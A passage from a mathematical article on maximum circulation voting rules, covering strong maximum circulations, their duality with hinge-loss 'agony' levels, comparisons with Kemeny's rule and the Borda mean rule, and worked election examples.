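2. For each arc, lower its capacity by one vote, keep every other capacity as it was, and find the largest total again.
3. If the total is still z\*, record the arc as strong.
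4. Put i above j whenever a path of recorded arcs leads from i to j.

Testing every arc in a graph with m arcs requires solving m + 1 maximum circulation problems. Lowering an arc's capacity by one vote is enough to test it because the capacities are whole numbers. This makes every maximum circulation an average of maximum circulations made up of whole votes. If a maximum circulation leaves even a fraction of a vote on an arc, at least one of the circulations in its average must leave a whole vote or more there.

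In the five-arc example, z\* is 3. Lowering any one of the arcs 1→2, 2→3, 1→4 and 4→3 to zero breaks one cycle, but the other still gives a total of 3, so all four are strong. Lowering 3→1 to zero breaks both cycles, and the total falls to 0.

For the raw votes of the fifteen-ballot election, z\* is 41 and the six tests give these results:

| Arc with one vote fewer | Largest total | Strong? |
|---|---|---|
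| A→B | 41 | yes |
| A→C | 41 | yes |
| B→C | 40 | no |
| C→B | 40 | no |
| B→A | 39 | no |
| C→A | 39 | no |

The totals can be checked from the balances. For example, if one vote for B over C remains, three votes against B must also remain to preserve its balance of −2. The smallest remainder then has three votes on A→B, one on B→C and one on A→C, for a total of five instead of four.

### One problem with a small penalty

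Atkinson and colleagues show that solving a single minimum-cost flow problem also finds all the strong arcs at once. This is the standard problem of finding the lowest-cost way to send quantities through a network with limited capacities.

The idea is to make filling an arc slightly less attractive than leaving a little unused. We split each arc, whose capacity is $q_{ij}$, into a main part with capacity $q_{ij} - \varepsilon$ and a small last part with capacity ε, where ε = 1/(m + 1). With $w_{ij}$ for the amount on the main part and $v_{ij}$ for the amount on the last part, the problem is

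$$\max \sum_{(i,j)} (w_{ij} + v_{ij}) \;-\; \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{(i,j)} v_{ij}$$

subject to $0 \le w_{ij} \le q_{ij} - \varepsilon$ and $0 \le v_{ij} \le \varepsilon$, with the combined amounts $w_{ij} + v_{ij}$ balancing at every candidate. Using the main part of an arc earns 1 per vote and using the last part earns slightly less, so a solution uses the last part only after filling the main one.

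The penalty has to be small enough not to reduce the total number of votes removed. There are m last parts of size ε, so the penalties add up to less than ε. Standard solution methods return amounts that are multiples of ε, so any reduction in the total would be at least ε, which is more than all the penalties combined. The solution is therefore a maximum circulation.

Among the maximum circulations, the penalty favours those that fill the fewest arcs. The average in the proof leaves at least 1/m of a vote unused on every strong arc. This is more than ε, so a single maximum circulation can leave the last part of every strong arc unused. Every maximum circulation fills all the other arcs, so the strong arcs are exactly the ones with $v_{ij} = 0$.

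In the five-arc example, ε is 1/6, and each filled arc lowers the score by 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. Cancelling one cycle in full fills three arcs and scores 3 − 3/36, while sending half a vote round each cycle fills only 3→1 and scores 3 − 1/36. A solver may return an uneven split, such as 1/6 on one cycle and 5/6 on the other, which scores the same as the even split and leaves votes on the same four arcs. The calculation also gives each candidate a score, which connects the method to a relaxed version of Kemeny's problem.

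### Reading off winners and ranks

The winners are the undominated candidates in the strong partial order. There is always at least one winner, because following arcs backwards through a graph without cycles eventually reaches a candidate with no incoming arc. The method gives the raw-vote circulation rule when applied to the vote graph and the margin circulation rule when applied to the margin graph.

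No remaining votes are against a winner, so a winner's balance is zero or positive. Therefore, with complete ballots, neither version can elect a candidate whose Borda count is below the average.

A winner may have no remaining votes for it either. Suppose one voter ranks A > B > C and another ranks C > A > B. The voters disagree about A and C and about B and C, so those four votes cancel. The two votes for A over B remain, so A is above B, and C is unrelated to both. A and C are joint winners. This result is reasonable because C ties with each of the others head to head, although A beats B and C beats neither.

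Some applications need a rank for every candidate. Any order that respects the strong partial order is a possible answer, but there may be a huge number of them. The 2023 version of the paper by Atkinson and colleagues suggests a ranking with ties, in which each candidate gets the best rank that the partial order allows. To find it, count the arcs on the longest path of remaining arcs that ends at the candidate, and add one:

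- In the five-arc example, 1 is first, 2 and 4 are joint second, and 3 is third.
- On the raw votes of the fifteen-ballot election, A is first, and B and C are joint second.
- In the two-ballot election, A and C are joint first, and B is second.

The last of these depends on giving every candidate its best possible rank. If each candidate instead got its worst possible rank, with no extra ranks added, C would tie with B for second. The votes don't support either placement over the other, so the partial order represents the votes more faithfully than a ranking based on it.

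### Running the method on margins

The margin graph of the fifteen-ballot election is a single cycle with margins of 7 on A→B, 5 on B→C and 3 on C→A. The smallest margin limits the circulation to 3 units on each arc, a total of 9. Subtracting this circulation leaves 4 on A→B and 2 on B→C, so the order is A > B > C, as under Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs.

The result differs from the raw-vote one because the margin graph has no arc from A to C. The balances are the same, but the part of A's surplus that offsets C's deficit now has to go through B, which leaves B above C. On the raw votes, A's direct votes against C can offset that deficit, so fewer votes remain. However, this cancels all fifteen votes comparing B with C, although B beat C by 10 to 5. Five of B's ten votes cancel against the five opposite votes, and the other five cancel around the cycle A→B→C→A. B and C have the same Borda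 count, but a reader who thinks a two-thirds majority should still count for something has a reason to cancel opposite votes first.

When three candidates form a majority cycle, the margin circulation rule always cancels the weakest majority completely. If the margins are distinct, the rule therefore gives the same order as Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs. If two margins tie for weakest, the circulation cancels both. Suppose A beats B by 5, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 3. Only the majority for A over B remains, so A and C are joint winners. Kemeny's rule has two best orders, A > B > C and C > A > B, so its winners are also A and C.

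With four candidates, cycles can have different lengths, and each unit sent round a longer cycle adds more to the total. In Aazami and Bray's four-candidate example, the arcs are A→C 11, C→D 9, D→A 7, B→C 5, B→D 3 and A→B 1. Every cycle includes D→A, so at most 7 units can go round cycles. Sending all 7 round A→C→D→A gives a total of 21. Sending 6 round that cycle and 1 round A→B→C→D→A gives 6 × 3 + 4 = 22, which is the maximum.

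That circulation cancels A's majority over B. The remaining margins are 5 for A→C, 4 for B→C, 3 for B→D and 2 for C→D, so A and B are joint winners, while Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs both elect A alone. The circulation with a total of 21 would have kept A's majority over B and produced the ranking A > B > C > D. It seems hard to justify cancelling that majority only because the cycle that contains it is one arc longer. But its margin is only 1, and Borda's rule would elect B, whose balance is +7 against +5 for A.

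## How the maximum circulation is related to Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule and the maximum circulation have opposite aims but are closely related. The size of the maximum circulation equals the lowest possible total penalty in a problem where a ranking of the candidates is penalized for each vote it contradicts. This ranking problem differs from Kemeny's only in the size of the penalties.

### Giving each candidate a level

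Give each candidate i a number $y_i$, its level, with better candidates higher. A vote for i over j costs nothing if i is at least one level above j. Otherwise it costs the shortfall:

$$\max(0,\; 1 + y_j - y_i).$$

The vote therefore costs 1 if the two candidates share a level, 2 if j is one level above i, and 3 if j is two levels above. The problem is to choose the levels with the smallest total charge. On the margins of the fifteen-ballot election, four choices cost the following:

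| Levels | A over B (7) | B over C (5) | C over A (3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| C 2, A 1, B 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| A 1, B and C 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| A 2, B 1, C 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The smallest total is 9, which is also the size of the maximum circulation on these margins.

To see why no choice of levels can cost less than a circulation removes, follow one vote's worth of flow round a cycle. Every rise in level along the way has to be undone before the flow returns to its start, so the changes in level add up to zero. Adding $1 + y_j - y_i$ over the arcs of a cycle therefore just counts the arcs. Since any circulation x is a sum of flows around cycles,

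$$\sum x_{ij} \;=\; \sum x_{ij}\,(1 + y_j - y_i) \;\le\; \sum x_{ij}\max(0,\,1 + y_j - y_i) \;\le\; \sum q_{ij}\max(0,\,1 + y_j - y_i).$$

The first inequality replaces negative terms with zero, and the second holds because a circulation stays within each arc's capacity $q_{ij}$. If a circulation and a set of levels have the same total, both are optimal. *Faster way to agony* (2019) uses the same test for graphs with one vote on each arc.

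This gives a quick check on the raw votes of the fifteen-ballot election, where the maximum circulation removes 41 votes. With A at level 1 and B and C at level 0, the 4 votes for B over A and the 9 for C over A count 2 each, and the 15 votes between B and C count 1 each. The total is 26 + 15 = 41, so no circulation can remove more.

### Why matching levels always exist

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a sum subject to linear constraints. Each maximization problem has a corresponding minimization problem, called its dual, and by the duality theorem the two have the same optimal value. Here we can prove this equality by constructing the levels from a maximum circulation.

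Draw a graph of the ways in which the circulation could change. Wherever votes remain on the arc i→j, draw a step from i to j worth +1, because the circulation could take another vote there. Wherever the circulation uses the arc i→j, draw a step from j to i worth −1, because it could give a vote back. A closed chain of steps with a positive total would make the circulation larger, so there is no such chain. We can therefore define $y_i$ as the largest total of any chain of steps that starts at i, counting 0 for not moving at all. These levels have two properties:

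- If votes remain on i→j, then $y_i \ge 1 + y_j$, because one possible chain from i steps to j and continues from there. Votes on this arc cost nothing.
- If the circulation uses i→j, then $y_j \ge y_i - 1$, so $1 + y_j - y_i$ is not negative.

The second property makes the first inequality above an equality, and the first property makes the second inequality an equality. The total charge therefore equals the size of the circulation. The levels are whole numbers because each is a sum of steps worth +1 or −1.

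### What the levels say about the order

Any best set of levels restricts every maximum circulation. If a vote has a positive charge, every maximum circulation must cancel it, because otherwise the totals would differ. If i is more than one level above j, no maximum circulation cancels a vote for i over j. Some votes for i over j can be cancelled while others remain only if i is exactly one level above j.

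So if the strong partial order places i above j, every best set of levels does too. A best set of levels can also order candidates that the strong partial order leaves unrelated. In the earlier election where A beats B by 5, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 3, the strong partial order leaves C unrelated to the other two. With A at level 1 and B at level 0, the total charge is at its minimum of 9 for any level of C from −1 to 2. Placing C at −1 gives A > B > C and placing it at 2 gives C > A > B, which are Kemeny's two best orders for this election.

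Atkinson and colleagues give a stricter test, called strong complementary slackness, which shows whether a maximum circulation is also strong. It has three conditions:

1. If the circulation takes nothing from i→j, then $1 + y_j - y_i \le 0$.
2. If it takes some of the votes on i→j but not all, then $1 + y_j - y_i = 0$.
3. If it takes all of them, then $1 + y_j - y_i > 0$.

Ordinary complementary slackness allows zero in the third condition and is enough to prove that a circulation is maximum. With the strict inequality, every arc that the circulation fills has a positive charge, so every other maximum circulation must fill it too, and none can leave votes on more arcs. In the example, placing C at level −1 fails the test because votes for B over C have zero charge, although the circulation cancels them all. Placing C at level 0 passes the test.

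Atkinson and colleagues use a 1956 theorem by Alan Goldman and Albert Tucker to show that every strong maximum circulation has levels that pass. The single flow problem with a small penalty, described earlier, also produces such levels.

Tatti (2019) proves in *Tiers for peers* that there is always exactly one best set of levels that puts every candidate as high as possible. This set also uses the fewest levels. In the example, it puts the two joint winners, A and C, at the top and B one level below.

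### Kemeny's flat charge

Kemeny's problem can also be stated as assigning candidates to levels to minimize a total penalty. A vote for i over j adds 1 to the penalty unless i is at least one level above j. If two candidates share a level, every vote between them adds 1, so separating them never increases the total. An assignment with the lowest total therefore gives a Kemeny order.

| Position of i and j | Kemeny's charge for a vote for i over j | Circulation's charge |
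|---|---|---|
| i one or more levels above j | 0 | 0 |
| Same level | 1 | 1 |
| j one level above i | 1 | 2 |
| j two levels above i | 1 | 3 |

The circulation's charge is known as a hinge loss because its graph is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Kemeny's charge jumps from 0 to 1 and then stays there, so it isn't convex. Atkinson and colleagues describe the maximum circulation problem as the dual of a convex relaxation of Kemeny's problem. Relaxing a minimization problem usually lowers its optimal value, but here the optimal value is at least as high as Kemeny's, because the hinge charge is never below Kemeny's at whole-number levels.

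Mangesh Gupte and co-authors introduced the hinge version in 2011 to find hierarchies in online social networks. They called it "agony" and showed that it is the dual of the maximum circulation problem. Tatti gives the similar example of a large company, where a manager is more likely to email her employees than they are to email her, so the direction of the messages suggests who ranks above whom. Tatti also extended the measure to arcs with different weights, as in an election where arcs carry different numbers of votes.

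Dorit Hochbaum and Asaf Levin's *Methodologies and Algorithms for Group-Rankings Decision* (2006) had earlier presented a broader model. Reviewers can report how strongly they prefer one option to another, and the model chooses scores that minimize the total penalty for departing from these reports. Atkinson and colleagues obtain Kemeny's problem from this model by having every voter ask for a gap of one level and setting the penalty to 1 whenever the gap is smaller. They obtain the agony problem by making the penalty equal to the size of the shortfall instead. The scores can be computed efficiently if the penalties are convex. Hochbaum's *The Separation, and Separation-Deviation Methodology for Group Decision Making and Aggregate Ranking* (2010) contrasts this with Kemeny's problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for solving it would also solve a large class of problems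 with no known efficient method.

A compromise between Kemeny's penalty and the hinge would grow with the length of a reversal, but less steeply than the hinge. Tatti shows that this makes the problem hard again. For example, if the penalty for a shortfall of z is the square root of z, finding the best levels is NP-hard when the problem also specifies how many levels are allowed. Flows can still solve the problem when the penalty rises faster than a straight line. The straight line is therefore the closest to Kemeny's penalty that these methods can handle.

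Other penalties lead to other familiar rules. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) fits scores so that their differences match the observed margins as closely as possible. With complete ballots, minimizing the squared errors gives the Borda count. Minimizing the absolute errors gives a problem whose dual also maximizes over balanced flows. In this dual, each arc can carry at most one unit, and each unit adds the arc's margin to the objective, whereas in the maximum circulation problem the margin is the limit and each unit adds 1.

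Cycles are also directly linked to the difficulty of Kemeny's problem. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (Zwicker, 2018) splits the margins into differences between candidates' scores and a cyclic part. In the fifteen-ballot election, the margins 7, 5 and 3 split into score differences of 2, 0 and −2 and a cyclic part of 5, 5 and 5. If the cyclic part is zero, Kemeny's rule gives the same order as the Borda count and is easy to compute. Subtracting the cyclic part is similar to removing a circulation, except that it can reverse a margin. It takes 5 from C's margin of 3 over A and leaves A ahead by 2, whereas a circulation on the margin graph can remove at most 3.

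### How far apart the two totals can be

Let K be the total weight of votes that Kemeny's order overrides, z\* the size of the maximum circulation, and n the number of candidates. On the same graph,

$$K \;\le\; z^* \;\le\; nK.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because removing a maximum circulation leaves no cycle. The remaining votes are then all consistent with some order, which overrides at most the z\* votes removed. Kemeny's order overrides the fewest votes possible, so K is at most z\*.

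For the right-hand inequality, we can split the circulation into cycles. Every cycle contains at least one vote that Kemeny's order overrides, since a chain of votes that only goes down the order can't return to its start. The cycles use each vote at most once, so there are at most K cycles, each with at most n votes. Placing the candidates on levels n − 1 down to 0 in Kemeny's order gives the same bound, because each overridden vote then contributes at most n.

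| Election | K | z\* | nK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen ballots, margins | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Fifteen ballots, raw votes | 18 | 41 | 54 |
| Aazami and Bray's four candidates, margins | 7 | 22 | 28 |

The fifteen-ballot margins reach the upper bound because the only cycle passes through all three candidates. The same happens whenever the margin graph is a single cycle through every candidate, so the gap between the two totals can grow in proportion to the number of candidates.

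The levels also improve the lower bound to $K \le z^*/2$. A vote for a candidate on a lower level over one on a higher level adds at least 2 to the hinge total but only 1 to Kemeny's. Each vote between candidates on the same level adds 1 to the hinge total, and for any order of those candidates, either that order or its reverse overrides at most half of these votes. An order built from the best levels in this way overrides at most z\*/2 votes, and therefore at most n/2 times as many as Kemeny's. This guarantee is useful with three or four candidates but weak with thirty.

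### Why the circulation compresses the ranking

In Aazami and Bray's four-candidate election, the two charges lead to different winners. A beats C by 11, C beats D by 9, D beats A by 7, B beats C by 5, B beats D by 3 and A beats B by 1. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs both choose A > B > C > D, while the margin circulation rule cancels A's majority over B and elects A and B jointly.

The levels A = B = 2, C = 1 and D = 0 prove that the circulation of 22 found earlier is the largest possible. D's majority of 7 over A adds 3 per vote, or 21, and A's majority of 1 over B adds 1, for a total of 22. If we give all four candidates separate levels in Kemeny's order, A's majority over B adds nothing, but D is now three levels below A, so each of the 7 votes adds 4 and the total rises to 28. Kemeny's rule counts 7 for D's majority over A however far apart the two are, so putting A and B on the same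 level would not reduce that amount.

If we increase A's margin over B and leave the others unchanged, Kemeny's order stays the same. The margin circulation rule continues to elect A and B jointly until this margin exceeds 5, which is B's margin over C. Above 5, the best levels put B on the same level as C instead, the circulation cancels B's majority over C, and A wins alone. The candidates never occupy more than three levels, because a fourth would add 7 to the penalty, while merging B with a neighbour adds at most 5.

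Whether distance should matter depends on what the result is for. If the levels are tiers of funding, people who preferred D to A have a greater complaint when A is three tiers above D than when it is one. In an election for a single office, all that matters to them is that A beat D. Their ballots don't record how far apart the two should be, so it seems hard to justify letting the length of the ranking decide whether A ties with B for first place.

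The hinge charge doesn't always separate the circulation from Kemeny's rule. In the earlier five-candidate election, D beats A by 6, A beats both C and E by 6, A beats B by 2, and C and E each beat D by 4. Kemeny's rule elects A and ranked pairs elects D. A maximum circulation sends 6 units through D's majority over A and can divide them equally between C and E. Together, the chains through C and E cancel all of D's majority, leaving 3 on A→C and A→E, 2 on A→B, and 1 on C→D and E→D. A therefore wins alone, as under Kemeny's rule.

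### Counting cycles instead of votes

A fractional cycle packing uses the same flows as a circulation but counts each unit of flow around a cycle once, instead of once for every arc. The largest possible count, P, is at most Kemeny's total, K, because each unit uses up an overridden vote. The maximum circulation is an upper bound on K.

The dual of the packing problem assigns every arc a non-negative value so that the values around each cycle add up to at least 1, and minimizes the sum over all arcs of the value times the number of votes. *An asymptotic bound for the Bermond–Thomassen Conjecture* (2026) sets out the version in which the limits apply to points instead of arcs. Kemeny's order corresponds to a value of 1 on each arc it overrides and 0 on the rest. The dual also allows fractional values, which can only lower the total, so it is a relaxation of Kemeny's problem.

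With up to four candidates, the bound is exact because the majority graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn with no arcs crossing. Four points can be drawn this way by placing one inside the triangle formed by the others. *Packing directed circuits exactly* (2010) cites a theorem by Lucchesi and Younger that in a planar graph the largest number of cycles with no arc in common equals the smallest number of arcs whose removal breaks every cycle. Treating each vote as a separate arc extends this to capacities. In the four-candidate election, both numbers are 7. The equality can fail in graphs that aren't planar, so P may be smaller than K when there are more than four candidates. Algorithms for Kemeny's rule use bounds of this kind to rule out orders. *Improved Bounds for Computing Kemeny Rankings* (Conitzer, Davenport and Kalagnanam, 2006) develops several from cycles in the majority graph,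 and *Lower Bounds on Kemeny Rank Aggregation with Non-Strict Rankings* (Akbari and Escobedo) extends the approach to ballots with ties.

We could also define a voting rule by counting cycles. The averaging argument that makes the strong partial order unique also applies to packings. An average of largest packings is another largest packing, and its remainder can't contain a cycle, since adding that cycle would make the packing larger. Keeping every arc on which some largest packing leaves votes would therefore give a single partial order.

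On the four-candidate margins, this order has A alone at the top. Sending all 7 units round A→C→D→A is a largest packing and leaves A's majority over B intact. On the raw votes of the fifteen ballots, two of the cancellations tabulated earlier each contain 18 cycles, which is the maximum because K is 18. One leaves A above B and B above C, and the other leaves A above both. Combining them gives A > B > C, which is Kemeny's order. So in both elections the disagreement with Kemeny's rule comes from giving longer cycles more weight, not from cancelling cycles.

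### Cancelling as few votes as possible

To keep as much of the evidence as possible, it seems more natural to cancel cycles until none remains while removing the fewest votes. Atkinson and colleagues call the result a minimum maximal circulation. Kemeny's problem also removes the fewest votes needed to leave no cycles, but it doesn't require each candidate to lose as many votes for as against. The size of a minimum maximal circulation is therefore at least K and at most z\*. For the raw votes of the fifteen ballots, K is 18, the minimum maximal circulation is 39 and z\* is 41.

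The drawback is that two minimum maximal circulations can order the same pair in opposite ways. This already happened to B and C in the fifteen-ballot election. Atkinson and colleagues show it with eight candidates and twelve votes. Four votes form the cycle 1→2→3→4→1. Another four are two pairs of opposite votes, one pair between 5 and 6 and the other between 7 and 8. The last four, 2→5, 6→1, 4→7 and 8→3, connect these pairs to the cycle. No circulation of fewer than six votes breaks all the cycles, and two circulations do it with exactly six:

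- Cancelling 3→4→7→8→3 and 5→6→5 leaves the path 1→2→3, so 1 is above 3.
- Cancelling 1→2→5→6→1 and 7→8→7 leaves the path 3→4→1, so 3 is above 1.

The graph doesn't change if we swap 1 with 3, 2 with 4, 5 with 7 and 6 with 8. Candidates 1 and 3 are therefore in identical positions, and any choice between the two circulations favours one of these candidates arbitrarily. Averaging the circulations doesn't help, because it leaves half a vote on 1→2 and on 3→4, and a whole vote on 2→3 and on 4→1, so the cycle 1→2→3→4→1 remains.

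The strong maximum circulation avoids the problem. Two maximum circulations remove eight votes each, and their average leaves half a vote on eight of the arcs. Candidates 2, 4, 6 and 8 are undominated, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 are unrelated to one another. Placing the even-numbered candidates at level 1 and the odd-numbered ones at level 0 gives a total charge of 8, which confirms that no circulation removes more than eight votes.

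Finding a minimum maximal circulation is also NP-hard. The proof starts from the minimum feedback arc set problem, which asks whether removing at most k arcs from a graph can break all its cycles and was already known to be NP-hard. Atkinson and colleagues turn any such question into one about circulations:

1. Replace each arc i→j by a path of three arcs, i→u→v→j, with its own new points u and v.
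2. Add two points s and t. For each path, add the arcs s→u and v→t.
3. Add k copies of an arc from t back to s.
4. Ask whether a circulation of at most 4k votes can break every cycle.

Each original arc now has its own four-vote cycle, s→u→v→t→s, which passes through the middle of the arc's path. If removing k arcs breaks all the cycles in the original graph, cancelling the k corresponding four-vote cycles breaks all the cycles in the new one, because it cuts the paths of those k arcs in the middle and uses up every return arc from t to s.

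Conversely, suppose a circulation of at most 4k votes breaks every cycle. If it uses all k return arcs, it must consist of k four-vote cycles, since no cycle through a return arc is shorter. The k corresponding arcs then break all the cycles in the original graph. If it leaves a return arc unused, it must have cancelled the middle of every path, which takes at least three votes per path. The original graph then has at most 4k/3 arcs. Some order of its points overrides no more than half of these arcs, which is fewer than k, so the answer to the original question is again yes.

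The construction multiplies the answer by exactly four, so approximate solutions carry over too. The Unique Games Conjecture is an unproved hypothesis about how hard certain constraint problems are to approximate. If it is true, no efficient method can always come within a fixed factor of the smallest circulation. But the graphs in the proof leave most pairs of candidates uncompared, which can't happen when every voter ranks everyone. This makes a large difference for Kemeny's problem. Hochbaum notes that good approximation methods exist when every pair has been compared, while none with a fixed factor is known for general graphs. The hardness proof therefore gives little information about elections with complete ballots. For those elections, the stronger objection to minimum maximal circulations is that they can give opposite results for the same pair.

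## Cancelling whole votes or only majority margins

Working on margins means cancelling opposite votes first. In the vote graph, a circulation can use a vote for B over A either in the two-vote cycle A→B→A or in a longer cycle with votes about other candidates. Longer cycles remove more votes, so a maximum circulation sometimes uses a vote in a longer cycle instead of cancelling it against its direct opposite. As a result, a Condorcet winner can lose the election.

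### A Condorcet winner who loses

The raw-vote and margin circulation rules give different results on the five ballots where Borda's rule fails the Condorcet criterion, three of A > B > C and two of B > C > A, with A the Condorcet winner. The balances are +2 for A, +4 for B and −6 for C, so at least six votes against C must remain. A circulation can leave exactly those six by cancelling A→B→A twice, A→B→C→A once and A→C→A once. This leaves two votes for A over C and four for B over C, so the raw-vote circulation rule elects A and B jointly. The margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 5 for B over C. They contain no cycle, so the margin circulation rule elects A alone.

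With three candidates and complete ballots, A at least shares the win. Suppose a vote for B over A remained. Since A has a surplus, votes for A over C would remain too. The circulation would then have to leave every vote for B over C, because otherwise it could cancel one vote on B→A and one on A→C and restore one on B→C, which would increase the total cancelled. B's balance would therefore have to exceed its votes over C. But B's balance is its margin over C minus A's margin over B, which is less than its votes over C, so no vote for B over A can remain.

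With four candidates, the Condorcet winner can drop out of the winners altogether. Let 51 voters rank A > B > C > D and 50 rank B > C > D > A. A is first on a majority of the ballots and beats every rival 51 to 50. The vote graph holds 606 votes. This is one maximum circulation, with the charges that follow from putting B at level 2, A and C at level 1, and D at level 0:

| Arc | Votes | Cancelled | Remaining | Charge per vote |
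|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 51 | 51 | 0 | 2 |
| A→C | 51 | 51 | 0 | 1 |
| A→D | 51 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| B→A | 50 | 2 | 48 | 0 |
| C→A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| D→A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2 |
| B→C | 101 | 49 | 52 | 0 |
| B→D | 101 | 0 | 101 | 0 |
| C→D | 101 | 50 | 51 | 0 |

The circulation cancels 303 votes, and the charges add up to 102 + 51 + 50 + 100 = 303, so no circulation can cancel more. Every arc it uses up has a positive charge, so it is also a strong maximum circulation. B wins alone, with A and C below it and D last.

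Most of the cancelled votes (196) lie on the cycle A→B→C→D→A. If we cancel only directly opposite votes, 50 pairs in each of A's three contests, we remove 300 votes, and the remaining votes have no cycle and give the ranking A > B > C > D. The raw-vote rule ranks B above A because it cancels three more of the 606 votes.

The result depends on whether C and D run, although every voter ranks both below B. If only A and B run, one vote for A over B remains and A wins. If C also runs, A and B win jointly. If D runs as well, B wins alone.

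B has 252 Borda points to A's 153 and is never below second place, so a reader who prefers Borda's rule to the Condorcet criterion may be content with this winner. But the raw-vote rule doesn't follow Borda's ranking either. At least in close elections, it follows the division between candidates above and below the average Borda score.

### Above and below the average

With complete ballots, n voters and k candidates, a candidate's balance is twice the Borda count minus n(k − 1), so it is positive exactly when the Borda count is above average. Cancelling circulations never changes the balances, so at least S votes must remain, where S is the sum of the positive balances. If exactly S remain, each is a vote for an above-average candidate over a below-average one, because any other vote would push the total above S.

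Whether only S votes can remain depends on whether there are enough direct votes. Here $b_i$ is the balance of candidate i, and M is the largest margin in the election.

1. A balance is a sum of k − 1 margins, so no balance is larger than (k − 1)M in either direction.
2. Even the losing side of a contest has at least (n − M)/2 votes.
3. For every above-average i and below-average j, try to leave $b_i |b_j| / S$ votes for i over j. These amounts give every candidate the right balance, and none is larger than (k − 1)M.
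4. The votes are there if (k − 1)M ≤ (n − M)/2, which is the same as

$$M \le \frac{n}{2k-1}.$$

When every margin is within this bound, the raw-vote rule ranks every above-average candidate above every below-average one and leaves all other pairs unranked. A candidate whose score is exactly average is not ranked against anyone, so it also counts as a winner. The bound allows contests as uneven as 60 to 40 with three candidates, about 57 to 43 with four and about 53 to 47 with ten. It is sufficient but not necessary. The fifteen-ballot election has a margin of 7, which exceeds its bound of 3, but the raw-vote rule still ranks A above B and C and leaves B and C unranked against each other.

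The levels explain why the rule stops at two groups. When two voters disagree about a pair of candidates, the hinge charge for their two votes totals 2 if the candidates are on the same level or neighbouring ones, 3 if they are two levels apart, and 4 if they are three apart. Each disagreement therefore penalizes placing the candidates more than one level apart, and a close election has many disagreements.

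Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker (2015), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, defined the Borda mean rule, which makes this division in every election. It puts candidates with above-average Borda scores in an upper group and those with below-average scores in a lower one. If a candidate is exactly at the average, it reports a tie between the possible placements. Their motivating case is a school whose teachers must split a class into a stronger and a weaker group, rather than find the best student. The Borda mean rule and the raw-vote rule agree in close elections but can differ in lopsided ones. In an example from Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, three voters all rank a first and b second, and disagree about the other three candidates. The Borda mean rule puts both a and b in the upper group, although every voter prefers a to b. The raw-vote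 rule elects a alone, because nobody ranks another candidate above a, so no cycle can pass through a.

The Borda mean rule is also a version of Kemeny's rule, one that divides the candidates into an upper and a lower group. A division's score is the sum of the margins of upper candidates over lower ones. Margins within the upper group cancel when we add its members' balances, so the score equals the sum of those balances, and it is largest when the group contains every candidate with a positive balance. Brandl and Peters prove that the axioms Young and Levenglick used to single out Kemeny's rule among rules that produce rankings also single out the Borda mean rule among rules that produce such divisions. The raw-vote rule therefore lies between Kemeny's rule for full rankings and its two-group version, and it moves towards the two-group version as the electorate becomes more evenly divided.

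This is a serious weakness in a rule for choosing a winner. If many voters rank the candidates at random, the margins grow roughly as the square root of the number of voters, while the bound grows in proportion to that number. A large electorate of this kind therefore almost certainly satisfies the bound, and the raw-vote rule then elects about half the candidates. A Condorcet winner is always among them, because a candidate who beats every other has a positive balance, but usually shares the win with several others.

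Repeating the rule on its winners helps in such cases. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, study procedures that remove low Borda scorers and recount the same ballots without them. Edward Nanson's rule of 1882 removes everyone at or below the average score, unless all the scores are equal, and a stricter variant removes only those below it. The University of Melbourne has used rules of this family, as did the city of Marquette, Michigan, until it repealed the ordinance in 1933 because the count was complicated. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate and always scores above the average, so they survive every round until nobody else is left. Within the bound, rerunning the raw-vote rule on its winners is the same as the stricter variant. Outside the bound, repeating the rule can fail, as it does with the 101 ballots, where the first round eliminates A.

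### Cancelling opposite votes first

In the margin graph, no arc leads to a Condorcet winner, so a circulation cannot use any of that candidate's arcs. The Condorcet winner therefore keeps its full margin over every other candidate and is the only winner.

The same argument works for the Smith set. Every member beats every outsider, so all the arcs between the two groups lead out of the set, and no cycle can include one because it could not return. The margins of members over outsiders are therefore never cancelled, and all the winners are in the Smith set. The circulation inside the set is also independent of the circulation outside it, so outsiders can't affect who wins. In the 101-ballot election, the Smith set is A alone, so C and D, who decided the election under the raw-vote rule, make no difference.

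It also follows that a winner's balance against the other members of the Smith set is never negative. The margin circulation rule therefore always elects a candidate whose Borda score is at least average when we delete everyone outside the Smith set from the ballots.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest in their paper's conclusion that the two-vote cycles be eliminated before looking for a strong maximum circulation. They note that this often removes fewer votes in total and makes a candidate who beats all the others the unique winner. It fits their principle less neatly, because if any cycle of votes is a tie, it isn't obvious why the shortest cycles should go first. The best answer seems to be that votes between A and B are the direct evidence about that pair, and the raw-vote rule can use up that evidence in settling comparisons between other pairs.

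Ding and colleagues provide a way to say exactly what divides the two versions. They prove that, with complete ballots, a rule depends only on margins if and only if it satisfies two conditions:

- Preferential Equality: if two voters both rank x immediately above y, the result is the same whichever of them swaps the two.
- Neutral Reversal: adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings changes nothing.

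The raw-vote rule satisfies Preferential Equality, since either swap moves one vote from x→y to y→x, so it must violate Neutral Reversal. The 101 ballots give an example. Adding a pair of voters, one ranking A > B > C > D and the other D > C > B > A, adds one vote to every arc. With 98 such pairs, B still wins alone. With 99 pairs, there are 200 votes for B over D, which is just enough for all the remaining votes to run directly from A and B to C and D. A then becomes a joint winner, even though the 198 new voters are evenly split on every pair of candidates.

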